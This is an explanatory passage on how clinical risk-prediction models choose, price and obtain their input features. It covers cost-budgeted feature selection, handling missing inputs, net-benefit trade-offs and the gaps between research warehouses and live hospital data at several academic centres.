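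This example assumes that sick patients are no more likely than anyone else to get the special test. In practice, as Churpek and colleagues note, staff tend to order lactate and blood gas tests only when a patient is actively deteriorating. Suppose that 70% of the true cases have the special test, even though only 40% of all patients do. The richer model then catches 59.5 cases, which is a large improvement but still 14 fewer than the simpler model.

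A hospital therefore needs to know the coverage among patients who turn out to have the condition, which may be very different from the coverage overall. Which patients the model misses also matters. The richer model can't catch any of the 30 patients who have the condition but didn't get the special test, and doctors were least worried about these patients. The simpler model catches about 22 of them if it works equally well for everyone, and these could be the most valuable alerts for an early warning tool.

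The calculation leaves out false alerts. The richer model may also raise fewer of these, because it scores fewer people. A full comparison would use net benefit to weigh the true cases each model finds against its false alerts.

Many models can also produce a score when inputs are missing. Feng and colleagues' full model scored every patient, although hardly anyone had all 163 measurements, and eCART can run with gaps as well. Scores from such models are less accurate for patients with many missing inputs, and a single AUROC for the whole group doesn't show by how much. Developers can show the difference by reporting accuracy separately for patients with and without the important tests.

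A hospital could also use both models, running the richer one for patients who have the special test and the simpler one for everyone else. In the example with uneven testing, this would catch 59.5 + 22 = 81.5 cases, more than either model alone. The hospital would then have to maintain two models and make sure that a 20% risk from one means the same as a 20% risk from the other.

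## How can developers choose features they will be able to get?

Researchers who compare a fuller model with a restricted one usually build the fuller model first, then remove inputs. A developer can also assign each input a cost before training and look for the most accurate model within a given budget.

A developer first has to remove every input that won't be in the record at the prediction time. A model that runs six hours after admission can't use a 30-hour blood culture at any price. A variable availability statement sets out the information needed to identify these inputs. The developer can then compare the remaining inputs, which can still differ enormously in how much time, money or blood they take.

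### Putting a price on each input

Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, compared methods that have to pay for their inputs. They also set out the problem that these methods try to solve. In slightly simplified notation, the developer looks for the classifier and the inputs that make this quantity as small as possible:

average over patients of [ℓ(f(xₛ), y) + α × c(S)], while c(S) ≤ B

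- S is the set of inputs used for a patient, and xₛ stands for their values.
- f is the classifier, and f(xₛ) is its prediction from those values.
- y is what really happened to the patient.
- ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from what happened.
- c(S) is the summed cost of the inputs in S.
- α is the weight on cost, or how much extra loss the developer will accept to save one unit of cost.
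- B is the most that anyone may spend on one patient.

Suppose adding a $10 lactate test lowers the average loss from 0.30 to 0.28. The test is worth including if α, the penalty per dollar, is below 0.002, because the total penalty of 10 × α is then smaller than the 0.02 reduction in loss.

Schütz and colleagues call B a hard budget and α a soft one. A soft budget allows more spending on patients who are hard to classify, but few hospital managers could say what α should be. A hard budget is easier to explain, although some patients may need more tests than it allows.

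### CoAI, step by step

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2022), in *CoAI*, developed a method for choosing features within a fixed budget. They tested it on three datasets, each with a different measure of what it takes to collect a feature.

The first dataset came from 14,463 emergency visits to a trauma centre in Seattle. The model had to predict which injured patients had a clotting disorder that makes them bleed more, so that the hospital could prepare before the ambulance arrived. The team rated each input by how long it takes to collect, using the average answer from a survey of staff at three emergency medical services. They assigned zero time to facts the dispatcher already had. They did the same for procedures such as putting in a breathing tube, because the crew knows whether it has done them.

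In the survey, responders also said they would be willing to spend an average of 50 seconds on a risk tool. PACT, an existing score for the same disorder, needs about eight minutes of data collection.

The second dataset covered about 142,000 intensive-care admissions. Every input counted equally, so the budget limited only how many inputs the model could use. The third dataset came from a national health survey of 13,442 American adults in the early 1970s and was used to predict death within ten years. Here, the team took the cost of laboratory tests from Medicare payments and treated physical examinations as free.

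Once every input has a cost, CoAI selects inputs in four steps:

1. It trains a model on all the inputs, whatever they cost.
2. It gives each input an importance score called a Shapley value. For one patient, this is the average change in the model's prediction when the input is added, over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. CoAI then averages the size of this change over all patients.
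3. It finds the set of inputs with the highest total importance whose total cost fits the budget. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing what to pack under a weight limit.
4. It trains a new model on the chosen inputs alone.

The third step can give a different answer from simply buying the best value first, as this invented example shows.

| Invented example | Seconds to collect | Importance | Importance per second |
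|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 30 | 6.0 | 0.20 |
| Blood pressure | 25 | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| Level of consciousness | 25 | 4.0 | 0.16 |

With 50 seconds available, choosing inputs in order of importance per second would select the breathing rate and leave too little time for either of the other two, for a total importance of 6.0. The knapsack method would select those two instead, for a total of 8.5. With only 30 seconds, it would select the breathing rate. An input can therefore drop out when more time is available, as the pulse sometimes did in the trauma data.

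CoAI can also assign a single cost to a group of inputs. A urine test gives several results, so once a model uses one of them, adding the others costs nothing more.

### What CoAI achieved

In the trauma data, CoAI did slightly better than PACT in about a tenth of the time. The last column of the table shows Erion and colleagues' estimates of cases caught nationwide divided by their estimate of 120,000 cases a year.

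| Trauma model | Time to collect inputs | AUROC | Cases caught when one alert in five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 7.9 minutes | 0.81 | 37% |
| CoAI | 50 seconds | 0.82 | 49% |
| CoAI | 7.9 minutes | 0.84 | 68% |

A model with every input would take 10.3 minutes and also scored 0.84, so the last two and a half minutes of questions and measurements did not improve the score. The eight-minute model has only a slightly higher AUROC than the 50-second one, but it would help crews find many more cases at the same rate of false alerts.

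Erion and colleagues estimate that the 50-second model would save 200,000 hours of data collection a year across the United States. That estimate assumes crews would otherwise use PACT on all of the roughly two million ambulance trauma calls, so it doesn't measure time saved over current practice. The accuracy comparison is fairer because the team retrained PACT's formula on the Seattle data, which improved it substantially, but they tested both models on patients from the same hospital.

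The trauma models whose inputs were easiest to collect relied mostly on dispatch information and on procedures such as resuscitation. These inputs partly reflect how ill the crew thought the patient was. The models were meant to warn a hospital that hadn't seen the patient yet, so the crew's judgment was useful information. Relying on it would be a weakness in a tool meant to warn the crew.

In intensive care, a model that used only the admission diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.75 and beat qSOFA, a quick bedside score with three inputs. With three inputs, CoAI reached 0.81 and beat APACHE IVa, which needs 27. The team tested these models on patients from a region of the country left out of training, which is a harder test than a random split. But a coded diagnosis can be harder to get than a heart rate, even though each counts as one input, so a hospital would still have to check when the diagnosis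 enters the record.

In the outpatient data, accuracy stopped improving about halfway through the range of budgets, and a simple regression did better than a model made of many decision trees.

CoAI adds up the importance of each input and the time needed to collect it as if the inputs were independent, and Erion and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Two kidney tests that provide nearly the same information will each get some of the credit, so the method may select both. Adding up the minutes makes sense for one responder doing one task after another, but in a hospital several people can work at once, and one blood sample can supply several tests.

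### Deciding patient by patient

CoAI uses the same inputs for every patient. Doctors, however, look at one result before deciding whether to order the next test, and methods known as active feature acquisition imitate this. The program starts with whatever is free, such as age. It then estimates how much each possible test would improve the prediction for this patient, weighs that against the cost, and either selects the best test or stops and gives its prediction.

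*P-CAFE* (Kashani, Cohen and Shaham, 2025) gives an example with diabetes. Blood glucose costs 1 unit, and HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months, costs 3. After the glucose test, the program stops and predicts diabetes for a patient with high glucose and other risk factors, or no diabetes for a healthy patient with normal glucose. It requests HbA1c only when the glucose result is in between.

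*Why Pay More When You Can Pay Less* had already applied this idea to intensive-care patients in 2017, with 33 possible inputs. The program first selected the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside score of how conscious a patient is.

P-CAFE uses two programs, a "guesser" that makes a prediction from the inputs revealed so far and an "agent" that picks the next input. Kashani and colleagues train the guesser first, hiding some inputs so that it learns to handle gaps. They then train the agent by trial and error. Each time the agent reveals an input, its reward is the rise in the probability the guesser assigns to the correct outcome, divided by the input's cost.

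They tested P-CAFE on MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, by predicting death in hospital from 17 measurements taken in the first 48 hours of intensive care. They set the costs themselves on a scale from 1 to 7. A temperature cost 1, a breathing rate 2, an oxygen saturation 6 and a glucose test 7, and all 17 together cost 46. With a budget of 20, P-CAFE used an average of 16 units per patient and had an AUROC of 0.88. With a budget of 30, it used 22 and reached 0.90. The best published model they compared it with used all 17 measurements and reached 0.87.

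P-CAFE may not be as good as these results suggest. Of the six other input-selection methods in the cost comparison, five had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.63, while ordinary logistic regression with all the inputs scored 0.85 on the same task. Those five were probably set up badly, so outperforming them is weak evidence that P-CAFE works well.

The costs are also hard to interpret. Erion and colleagues had already criticized an earlier study for rating the convenience of inputs from 1 to 10, because the total has no clear meaning. P-CAFE's scale has the same problem. In intensive care, a monitor normally measures oxygen saturation continuously, so a program that skips it saves the hospital almost nothing.

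A separate version of P-CAFE can also choose text inputs, including the discharge summary. Doctors write this summary at the end of the stay, so using it to predict death during the stay is label leakage. Assigning a cost to each input doesn't prevent this if the developer includes inputs that don't exist yet at the time of prediction.

### A $30 budget for 21 diagnoses

Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, used real prices and a harder task. The program had to identify which of 21 acute conditions a patient had, starting from vital signs and buying groups of tests at 2026 Medicare rates. The data came from 202,971 admissions in MIMIC-IV. Buying all 30 groups would cost $408.80, but the budget was $30.

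At each step, the program gives every group of tests it can still afford a score:

score = expected information gain − λ × cost

The expected information gain is how much the result should reduce the program's uncertainty about the diagnosis. λ plays the same role as α, converting dollars into units of information. The program buys the group with the highest score. In the version Bingham's theory describes, it stops when no group scores above zero.

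Spending an average of $27.07, the program reached a macro-F1 of 0.18. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 is its average over the 21 conditions, weighting rare and common ones equally. A condition would have an F1 of 0.18 if the program found 18% of the patients who had it and was right 18% of the times it named that condition.

The program was far too inaccurate for clinical use. It named the correct condition for 26.5% of patients, and for 19.5% in another analysis with the same budget. Without buying any tests, a program could get about 10% right by relying on how common each condition is. Even with five conditions to choose from, the tested program was right only 45% of the time.

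The budget may not be the main reason. Bingham notes that laboratory tests alone can't settle many of these diagnoses, and the program had no notes or symptoms. The main results don't include a score for a model with all 30 groups, so we can't tell how much the $30 limit reduced accuracy.

In this experiment, the program could buy any test recorded during the stay, including tests that doctors ordered days later. Bingham also ran a more realistic version with 64,766 admissions, in which the program had to decide at 12 hours and could buy only tests recorded by then. It achieved a macro-F1 of 0.188 and spent an average of $17.28. The two scores can't be compared because the patients were different, but the more realistic version is just as far from clinical use.

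Considering cost when choosing tests saved little money. Nearly all of the saving came from doing fewer tests, with some loss of accuracy. In a sample of 2,000 patients, a program that ignored cost when choosing tests spent $29.05 and had a macro-F1 of 0.194. When it took cost into account but kept buying tests, it spent $28.52 and scored 0.190. Letting it stop early cut the spending to $20.31 and the score to 0.176.

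Methods can also stop too early. Seven of the other methods that Bingham tested stopped on their own in at least 87% of cases, usually after acquiring little or nothing. If each test adds only a little information by itself, its cost can outweigh its value, even when several tests together would be worth acquiring.

### When a fixed list is enough

Most simple methods for choosing tests consider only the next test, so they can miss one that is useful only in combination with others. Schütz and colleagues created an artificial dataset to measure this. One input contains no information about the outcome but indicates which of the other inputs are worth acquiring. With three groups of inputs, a program that plans ahead needs an average of 3.25 inputs to get the right answer, while one that considers only the next input needs 5.69.

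Planning ahead helped less in real data, and the programs designed to do it were often unstable during training. Using the same fixed list of inputs for every patient was among the best methods for predicting death in intensive care and for diagnosing diabetes, but choosing inputs separately for each patient did clearly better on data from a clinical trial.

Erion and colleagues also found that their fixed list beat a method that chose inputs for each patient, although they had to adapt that method to produce risk scores. They point out that a fixed list also lets staff know in advance what they will have to collect. A developer should probably try a fixed list first and move to patient-by-patient selection only if it is clearly better.

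### Why stored records flatter these methods

None of these programs ordered a real test. In a study on stored records, "ordering" a lactate test means revealing a value already recorded. The value is there only because a doctor ordered the test, often out of concern about the patient, so the program can learn that revealing it is useful even if the result itself adds little information.

In *Deconfounded Bellman Planning for Budgeted Active Feature Acquisition*, Wang (2026) measured how badly the record of which tests patients received can mislead a model. Wang added decoy tests to intensive-care data. Their results were pure noise, but sicker patients were more likely to have had them. Four methods scored AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 when they had access to the record of which tests each patient had received. Wang then simulated a hospital where the program orders the tests, so that having a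 result no longer indicates how sick the patient is. The AUROCs fell by 15 to 22 points, and the methods used nearly all of a limited test budget on decoys.

Wang's own method, LIBRA, is meant to separate the value of a test result from the value of knowing that someone ordered the test. It chose no decoys, and its AUROC fell by only about one point. But on real records from two of the patient groups he studied, LIBRA looked slightly worse with this correction than without it. A model can score better on stored records by using the fact that a test was ordered, so those records can't show which version would work better on a ward.

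The burdens LIBRA accounts for include the volume of blood taken, which matters because repeated sampling can make intensive-care patients anaemic. In simulations on 75,482 hospital stays, it reduced the blood drawn by 57% to 89% without losing accuracy. Wang says hospitals would have to run it without acting on its output, and then test it in randomized trials, before using it in care.

Further blood tests barely improved one model that predicted kidney injury from data recorded during surgery. Its AUROC was 0.824 with none of these tests and 0.830 with all of them. A developer can make this comparison before building anything more complicated. If the two figures are this close, there is little reason to choose tests patient by patient.

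### When an input is missing at run time

Even a carefully chosen input will sometimes be missing. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The patient record calculated the risk automatically during anaesthesia, when the patient was unconscious and the doctor could no longer fill in missing facts. The developer has to decide in advance what the software will do when an input is missing.

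One option is imputation, which means replacing a missing value with an estimate. The simplest estimate is the average for all patients, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose the average lactate is 2, but patients with very low blood pressure and fast breathing average 4. If the software fills in 2 for one of these patients, someone who is probably very ill will look ordinary. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* therefore recommends estimating the missing value from the patient's other data instead.

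Missing values are harder to estimate for one patient than for a research dataset. Common research methods estimate them from the whole dataset at once. Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2020), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, point out that many methods need immediate access to data from similar patients, which makes these methods unsuitable for routine care as they stand.

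Developers can solve this by fitting the imputation formulas during development and storing them with the model. *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* did this for surgical patients, whose age, sex, type of anaesthetic and outpatient status were always known when the calculation ran. *missForestPredict* is a newer tool for imputing values in new patients. The software can also show how uncertain the estimate is. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a paper on patients with COVID-19, proposes filling in each missing value several times with different plausible values and reporting the resulting range of risks.

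Imputation usually assumes that a missing value resembles the values of similar patients who were tested. If doctors skipped the test because they could see that the patient was well, the estimate will tend to be too high. Imputation can also hide a broken data connection, because the model keeps producing believable scores.

Developers can also train a separate model for each combination of missing inputs. Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, call these pattern submodels. With two inputs there are four patterns: both present, only the first, only the second, or neither. Developers train each submodel only on past patients with that pattern, and the software uses the one that matches the new patient, without imputing anything. In the paper's simulations and in data on 9,105 seriously ill patients, the submodels generally predicted better than imputation.

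The number of possible patterns of available and missing inputs doubles with every input, so ten inputs give 1,024 patterns and twenty give more than a million. Most never occur, but some will occur in too few patients to train a submodel. In *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024) offer a version of the submodel approach designed to be practical inside an EHR. They create each submodel by adjusting the original model's weights.

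Pattern submodels also learn from doctors' decisions. The submodel for patients without a lactate result will mostly have been trained on patients nobody was worried about, so it will tend to predict low risks. That works as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. If the laboratory's analyser breaks down, very sick patients will have no lactate result either, and the submodel will underestimate their risk. Mercaldo and Blume compared their method with an alternative from earlier work, which trains each submodel on everyone who has the inputs it needs and ignores any other inputs they have. This avoids learning from the fact that a result is missing, but it predicts less well when that fact is informative.

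Finally, the software can withhold the score. This is the safest choice when a vital input is missing, because it keeps staff from acting on a bad score. But the patients without a score may include some who most need one. Epic's newer sepsis model, for example, can't reliably warn of sepsis that develops before the first blood count is ready. Staff may also take a blank space to mean low risk, so the display should show that the score is unavailable and which input is missing.

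A developer can combine these approaches by refusing to score patients who lack one or two essential inputs and imputing the rest. Developers have to test the model with whatever rule they choose, because an AUROC from patients with complete data is a poor guide to how the model will perform when inputs are often missing. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* stresses that developers need to plan imputation across development, validation and deployment together.

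### Is the extra test worth its burden?

A hospital may still have to choose between a model that needs an extra test and one that uses only routine data. Net benefit puts the two on the same scale:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × [t ÷ (1 − t)]

Here t is the alert threshold. A doctor who acts at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth, of a true positive.

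In this invented example, a hospital applies both models to the same 1,000 patients with a threshold of 10%.

| Invented example, per 1,000 patients | Model with the extra test | Model with routine data |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 75 |
| False positives | 170 | 180 |
| False positives ÷ 9 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 61.1 | 55.0 |
| Net benefit per patient | 0.0611 | 0.0550 |

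The difference is 0.0061 per patient, so testing 1,000 people is as beneficial as finding about six more true cases with no additional false alarms, before subtracting the burden of the tests. That is 164 tests (1,000 ÷ 6.11) for each extra true case. The richer model is better only if the burden of one test, including its cost, delay and discomfort, is less than 1/164 of the value of finding one true case.

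The staff can decide by asking how many patients they would test to find one more who needs treatment. If they would test 500, the extra test is worthwhile, but if they would stop at 50, they should use the routine model. They can also ask whether they would pay about $4,900 for each extra true positive, which is the cost at $30 a test.

Late results make the test less worthwhile. Suppose only 60% of results arrive in time, the patients whose results do are typical, and the routine model scores everyone else. The hospital still runs 1,000 tests but gets only 60% of the gain, so it needs 273 tests for each extra true positive.

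Testing fewer people can make an extra test worthwhile. For many patients, the routine model will predict a risk so high or so low that the extra result couldn't change what staff do. If all the gain comes from 300 patients whose predicted risk is near the threshold, the hospital can test only those 300. It then needs 49 tests for each extra true positive instead of 164, so even staff who would accept no more than 50 could agree to the test.

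## Can hospitals make more features available instead of dropping them?

A hospital can also keep the model with more features and work on supplying its inputs. Many features that a model can't read already exist somewhere in the hospital. A heart monitor's software may hold its tracings, and yesterday's prescriptions may be held until an overnight transfer. Leaving out such a feature can lower the accuracy of every model that would have used it. Connecting it takes work, but later models can use the same connection. A long list of features can work on live data, as it has for eCART, the deterioration model with 97 inputs.

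A better data supply can close only some of the gaps, however.

| Why the model lacks the feature | Would a better data supply help? |
|---|---|
| The value reaches the research database too late | Yes, with a live connection |
| The value is in separate software | Yes, with another connection |
| The hospital uses its own codes or units | Yes, once someone has translated them |
| A nurse enters the value hours after measuring it | Only if a monitor sends it directly or the nurse's routine changes |
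| Nobody ordered the test | No |
| Staff create the value after the decision, like a billing code | No |

### The overnight copy and the live record

Developers usually train their models on a research copy of the record, called a research data warehouse. At the University of Michigan, one program copies most of the data out of the EHR each night, and a second program later moves them into the warehouse. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports that a new entry typically took between a day and a week to arrive. That delay hardly matters for research on past patients, but a model that used the warehouse to score today's patients would have very little data from their current stay.

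The live record is up to date, but staff are still changing it. A doctor may order a drug at 9 am and cancel it at 10 am, and a model that runs in between will treat the order as real. In Michigan, the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. The warehouse identified inpatients by a code that can change during a stay, so the live system had to identify them from the hospital's list of occupied beds.

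When a model trained on warehouse data runs live, its inputs can differ from the warehouse values for the same patient on the same day. Developers may not notice, because the live values look normal.

### Separating changed data from changed patients

A model can do worse in live use because patients or treatments have changed since its training, which is the usual explanation, or because the data supply has changed. Ötles and colleagues tested these explanations against each other with their model, which predicts which inpatients will develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. The model uses 8,070 yes-or-no features, most of them about medications, diagnoses and where in the hospital the patient has been.

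The team built a second data route that delivered medications, vital signs and locations within eight hours, about the length of a nursing shift. They ran the model silently every day from July 2020 to June 2021. Later, they extracted data on the same hospital stays from the warehouse and ran the model again.

| Hospital stays | Data source | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 0.778 |
| 2020–21 | Warehouse | 0.783 |
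| 2020–21 | Live | 0.767 |

The first two rows differ only in the patients and their care, and the last two only in the data source. The total fall is the sum of the two changes:

total fall = fall due to time + fall due to data source

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The model did slightly better on the new patients, even though the pandemic had changed much of the hospital's work. The entire drop in performance came from the data supply. The drop was small and not statistically significant, and the study covered only one model at one hospital.

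Ötles and colleagues also report that calibration got worse, mostly because time had passed. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. It rose from 0.163 to 0.186 between the two years and to 0.189 on live data. These figures are weak evidence about either cause, because the predicted probabilities were already far too high. Only about 0.7% of patients developed the infection, so predicting a 0.7% risk for every patient would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007.

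Differences between the live data and the warehouse data helped explain the fall in AUROC. About 77% of the features differed at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Using data from the first half of the study, the team replaced one group of live features at a time with the warehouse version. Replacing the medication history raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, and no other group raised it by more than 0.005.

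The live system had to combine two sources to cover a patient's medications over the past 90 days, because the most recent prescriptions had not reached the warehouse yet. This was surprising, since a 90-day medication history seems like information that would already be complete.

Some of the problems were easy to fix. The two data routes had processed the same location codes differently, which the hospital could fix by running the same program on both. The team also replaced drug orders with records of drugs that patients had received. These records appear later than orders, but staff rarely change them afterwards.

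Some of the lost accuracy may be impossible to recover. The warehouse contains corrections that staff made after the model would have run, so the model's AUROC of 0.783 on warehouse data may be higher than any live system could achieve. Most alerts would have been false even with better data. At the chosen threshold, the model produced about 27 false alerts for each correct one on the 2019–20 warehouse data (a positive predictive value of 3.6%) and about 37 live (2.6%).

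A live data supply can also fail. The Michigan system did not run on 10 of 356 days. For 46 hospital stays, the highest live score differed from the highest warehouse score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many days when the live system failed.

### What Stanford, Duke and SickKids built

DEPLOYR, the Stanford system that ran 12 blood-test models silently, starts the model, fetches and converts the patient's data, calculates the score and shows it to a clinician. To monitor its models, it saves each prediction with the features used, then looks up what happened to the patient. Corbin and colleagues can therefore see whether accuracy is falling and whether the average value of a feature has suddenly changed. The saved features are also an exact record of the data the model had when it made the prediction. Ötles and colleagues want hospital databases to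 keep this kind of history, because a warehouse that overwrites old values can't provide it.

The team has published the code, but it depends on Stanford's data layout and Epic's software. Another hospital would have to rewrite the parts that fetch and convert data, where most of the availability problems arise.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke University's hospital in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch, which estimates the risk of sepsis for patients who arrive through the emergency department. The system fetches new data from the EHR every five minutes and updates each patient's risk every hour. Specially trained nurses review the high-risk patients on a tablet and phone the emergency doctors about them.

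The project began in April 2016 as a 12-month pilot, and Sepsis Watch went live in November 2018. It took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or four people working full-time for a year, not counting the many students and trainee doctors who helped. Duke had spent an estimated $220,000 on an earlier, simpler model, and Sendak and colleagues say that Sepsis Watch cost significantly more.

The 8,000 hours cover the whole project, including the design of the app and the nurses' workflow, so they overstate the work of supplying the data. A hospital installing a simple model would still need to do much of the other work. But the data needed attention until the launch. During a three-month silent run, the team had to match the live data to the model again because some formats had changed.

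Even this team simplified its model to save work. For the first live version, it removed a component that estimated how each measurement changed between readings, because doing so barely reduced performance. Sepsis Watch also has no direct connection to bedside monitors. It uses vital signs only after a nurse has verified them in the record, so it receives them late if they are entered late.

The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto started with its data supply rather than a single model. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the hospital's PREDICT programme, which began in 2023. The hospital reorganized its EHR data into 18 tables, such as visits, medications and laboratory results. All of the programme's models use these tables, as do other research projects and management reports.

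The tables refresh once a day, and the hospital is adding live feeds. A daily refresh is enough for some projects, such as one that produces predictions each morning before the doctors' rounds and one that identifies children with cancer who are likely to vomit, so that pharmacists can improve their preventive treatment. But a third project has to run at a set time before each operation, and the operating schedule can change during the day.

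PREDICT also tries to prevent models from training on data they won't have when they are used. For vital signs, its developers use the time of entry into the record instead of the time of measurement. Before a model reaches clinicians, it runs silently on the live system. Every night, a program checks the past month's features for missing and implausible values, which should reveal a broken connection before many patients receive inaccurate scores.

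Yan and colleagues say that creating the shared tables took a lot of time and resources but give no figures. They had not yet reported whether any of the models helped patients.

### What data standards leave open

If every hospital stored its data the same way, developers could build these connections once. Two widely used standards make this partly possible. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) defines how programs request and send items from a patient's record, such as a laboratory result. The OMOP Common Data Model defines a set of tables for research databases, with a shared vocabulary for their contents. FHIR is therefore more useful for fetching live data, and OMOP for training a model on data from several hospitals.

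DEPLOYR uses FHIR where it can, partly because US law requires health software to support it. But a FHIR message can still contain test codes or units that differ from those the model was built to use. One hospital may label its lactate test "LAC2" and another "1407", and someone has to find out whether these are the same test. A creatinine of 1.0 milligram per decilitre is the same as 88 micromoles per litre, so a program that ignores the unit could read a healthy European patient's 88 as milligrams per decilitre, a value far above those seen in kidney failure.

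OMOP's vocabulary can solve this, but only after staff match each local code to a standard code. Neither standard can make nurses enter readings sooner or supply results for tests that nobody ordered.

Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2021), in *A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals*, decided that this matching would require too many resources. Most of them worked for Dedalus, which sells an EHR called ORBIS, and they built models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at four German hospitals that use it. Because the hospitals shared this software, most of the data were in the same tables, and only the program that extracts clinical notes needed changing. Each hospital still used different codes for laboratory tests and vital signs.

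Their solution was to standardize the list of features but train a separate model at each hospital. Each model learns from its own hospital's codes, so nobody has to translate them. Laboratory values become "low", "normal" or "high" according to their reference ranges. This avoids the problem of units but discards information, since a slightly raised lactate and a life-threatening one both become "high".

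The delirium models had an average AUROC of 0.82 at the end of the first day and 0.95 at discharge, when a prediction is of little use because the patient is leaving. These figures come from stored data, with diagnosis codes as the outcome, so live performance could be lower. One of the four hospitals, a small one specializing in psychiatry, had no medication or vital-sign data in its EHR. Its delirium model still scored 0.83 on the first day, so a shared pipeline can be useful even where some of its inputs are missing.

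Training a separate model at each hospital requires every hospital to have enough past cases. But at one of the four sites, the locally trained delirium model did much better than one from the development hospital, especially on the first day.

### Models pretrained on whole records

Pretrained models could reduce the number of past cases a hospital needs. Developers first train such a model on the records of a great many patients, without any particular diagnosis in mind. The model commonly learns to predict the next event in each patient's sequence of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. A hospital can then adapt it to a specific task, such as predicting kidney injury, with fewer examples than it would need to train a model from scratch. Epic has trained models of this kind on de-identified records pooled from its customers.

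Supporters argue that these models get more out of the data hospitals already have. Yan and colleagues may use them at SickKids in place of features chosen for each project. They cite five studies that report promising accuracy, efficiency or resistance to changes in the data. Lin Lawrence Guo, one of the paper's two first authors, also worked on three of them, so this support is not independent.

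The claim is most plausible for rare outcomes and small hospitals, where a model trained from scratch has few cases to learn from. When there are many cases, there may be little more to extract from the data. In the suicide study described earlier, which had about 98,000 cases, adding some 1,400 detailed items from the record raised the AUROC by only 0.01.

Pretraining doesn't make a missing feature available either. A model that uses the whole sequence of events needs all of them to arrive live, in the right order and with the right codes, so it may be more exposed than a model with ten inputs to the kind of mismatch Ötles and colleagues found. It can also learn from billing codes that staff assigned after discharge, unless its developers remove them or date them correctly. A hospital could test this by running a pretrained model and an ordinary one silently on the same live data.

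### A delirium model at a second hospital

Mount Sinai in New York has tested whether a model that uses many kinds of data can move to another hospital without retraining. The model predicts delirium, a sudden confusion that is common in older inpatients and that staff often miss. Its inputs include laboratory results, vital signs, words from doctors' and nurses' notes, and heart-tracing measurements from separate software (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*).

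Every day, the model scores patients aged 60 or over outside intensive care, and a specialist team uses the scores to decide whom to assess for delirium. In live use at the original hospital, the model had an AUROC of 0.94, a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 90%.

*AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a study in which the same model ran live at Mount Sinai Morningside, another hospital in the group.

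| Live use | Original hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Positive predictive value | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| False alarms for each correct one | About 4 | About 3 |

The AUROC fell only slightly, although the patients at the second hospital were older and differed in many other ways. The positive predictive value was higher there, perhaps because delirium was more common. Each false alarm leads to one bedside assessment, so three or four false alarms for each correct alert may be acceptable to a team whose job is to do these assessments.

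The true sensitivity is probably lower than 83%. We can calculate from Friedman and colleagues' figures that they counted roughly 540 cases among 19,615 admissions. That is close to the 519 admissions in which an assessment found delirium, yet the team assessed patients in only 3,031. The team therefore seems to have counted unassessed patients as not having delirium. Since it gave priority to patients the model had flagged, it would often have overlooked cases that the model missed.

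Yesil also reports that the monthly detection rate at the second hospital rose from 9.2% to 19.6% after the hospital introduced the model. Friedman and colleagues define this rate as the share of assessments that find delirium. If the second study used the same definition, staff became better at choosing whom to assess but did not necessarily find twice as many cases.

The two hospitals belong to the same health system, which may have made it easier to supply the same inputs at both. Other delirium models have had mixed results outside their original hospital. *External Validation of a Machine Learning Based Delirium Prediction Software* reports an AUROC above 0.92 at an outside hospital, but only after retraining. *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model* cites PRIDE, a model whose AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.721 in external validation. Huang, Lu and colleagues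 (2026), in *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, say it is uncertain how rigorously researchers have validated such models and how ready they are for clinical use. The Mount Sinai result shows that a model with many kinds of input can transfer, but it is weak evidence that most will.

### Who can afford to build the supply

Michigan, Stanford, Duke, SickKids and Mount Sinai are large academic centres with their own data scientists. Sendak and colleagues warn that hospitals without such staff may face extra costs and barriers. A small hospital would find it hard to spare four people for a year, and fewer patients would benefit from the result.

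Building a data supply is easier to justify when several models share it. Duke later used its new infrastructure for other models, and SickKids planned for this from the start. Suppose the data supply takes 6,000 hours to build and each model takes another 1,000. One model would take 7,000 hours, but ten would average 1,600 each. These figures leave out maintenance, which continues for as long as the models run. Each EHR update can break a connection, so a hospital also needs someone to notice and repair it.

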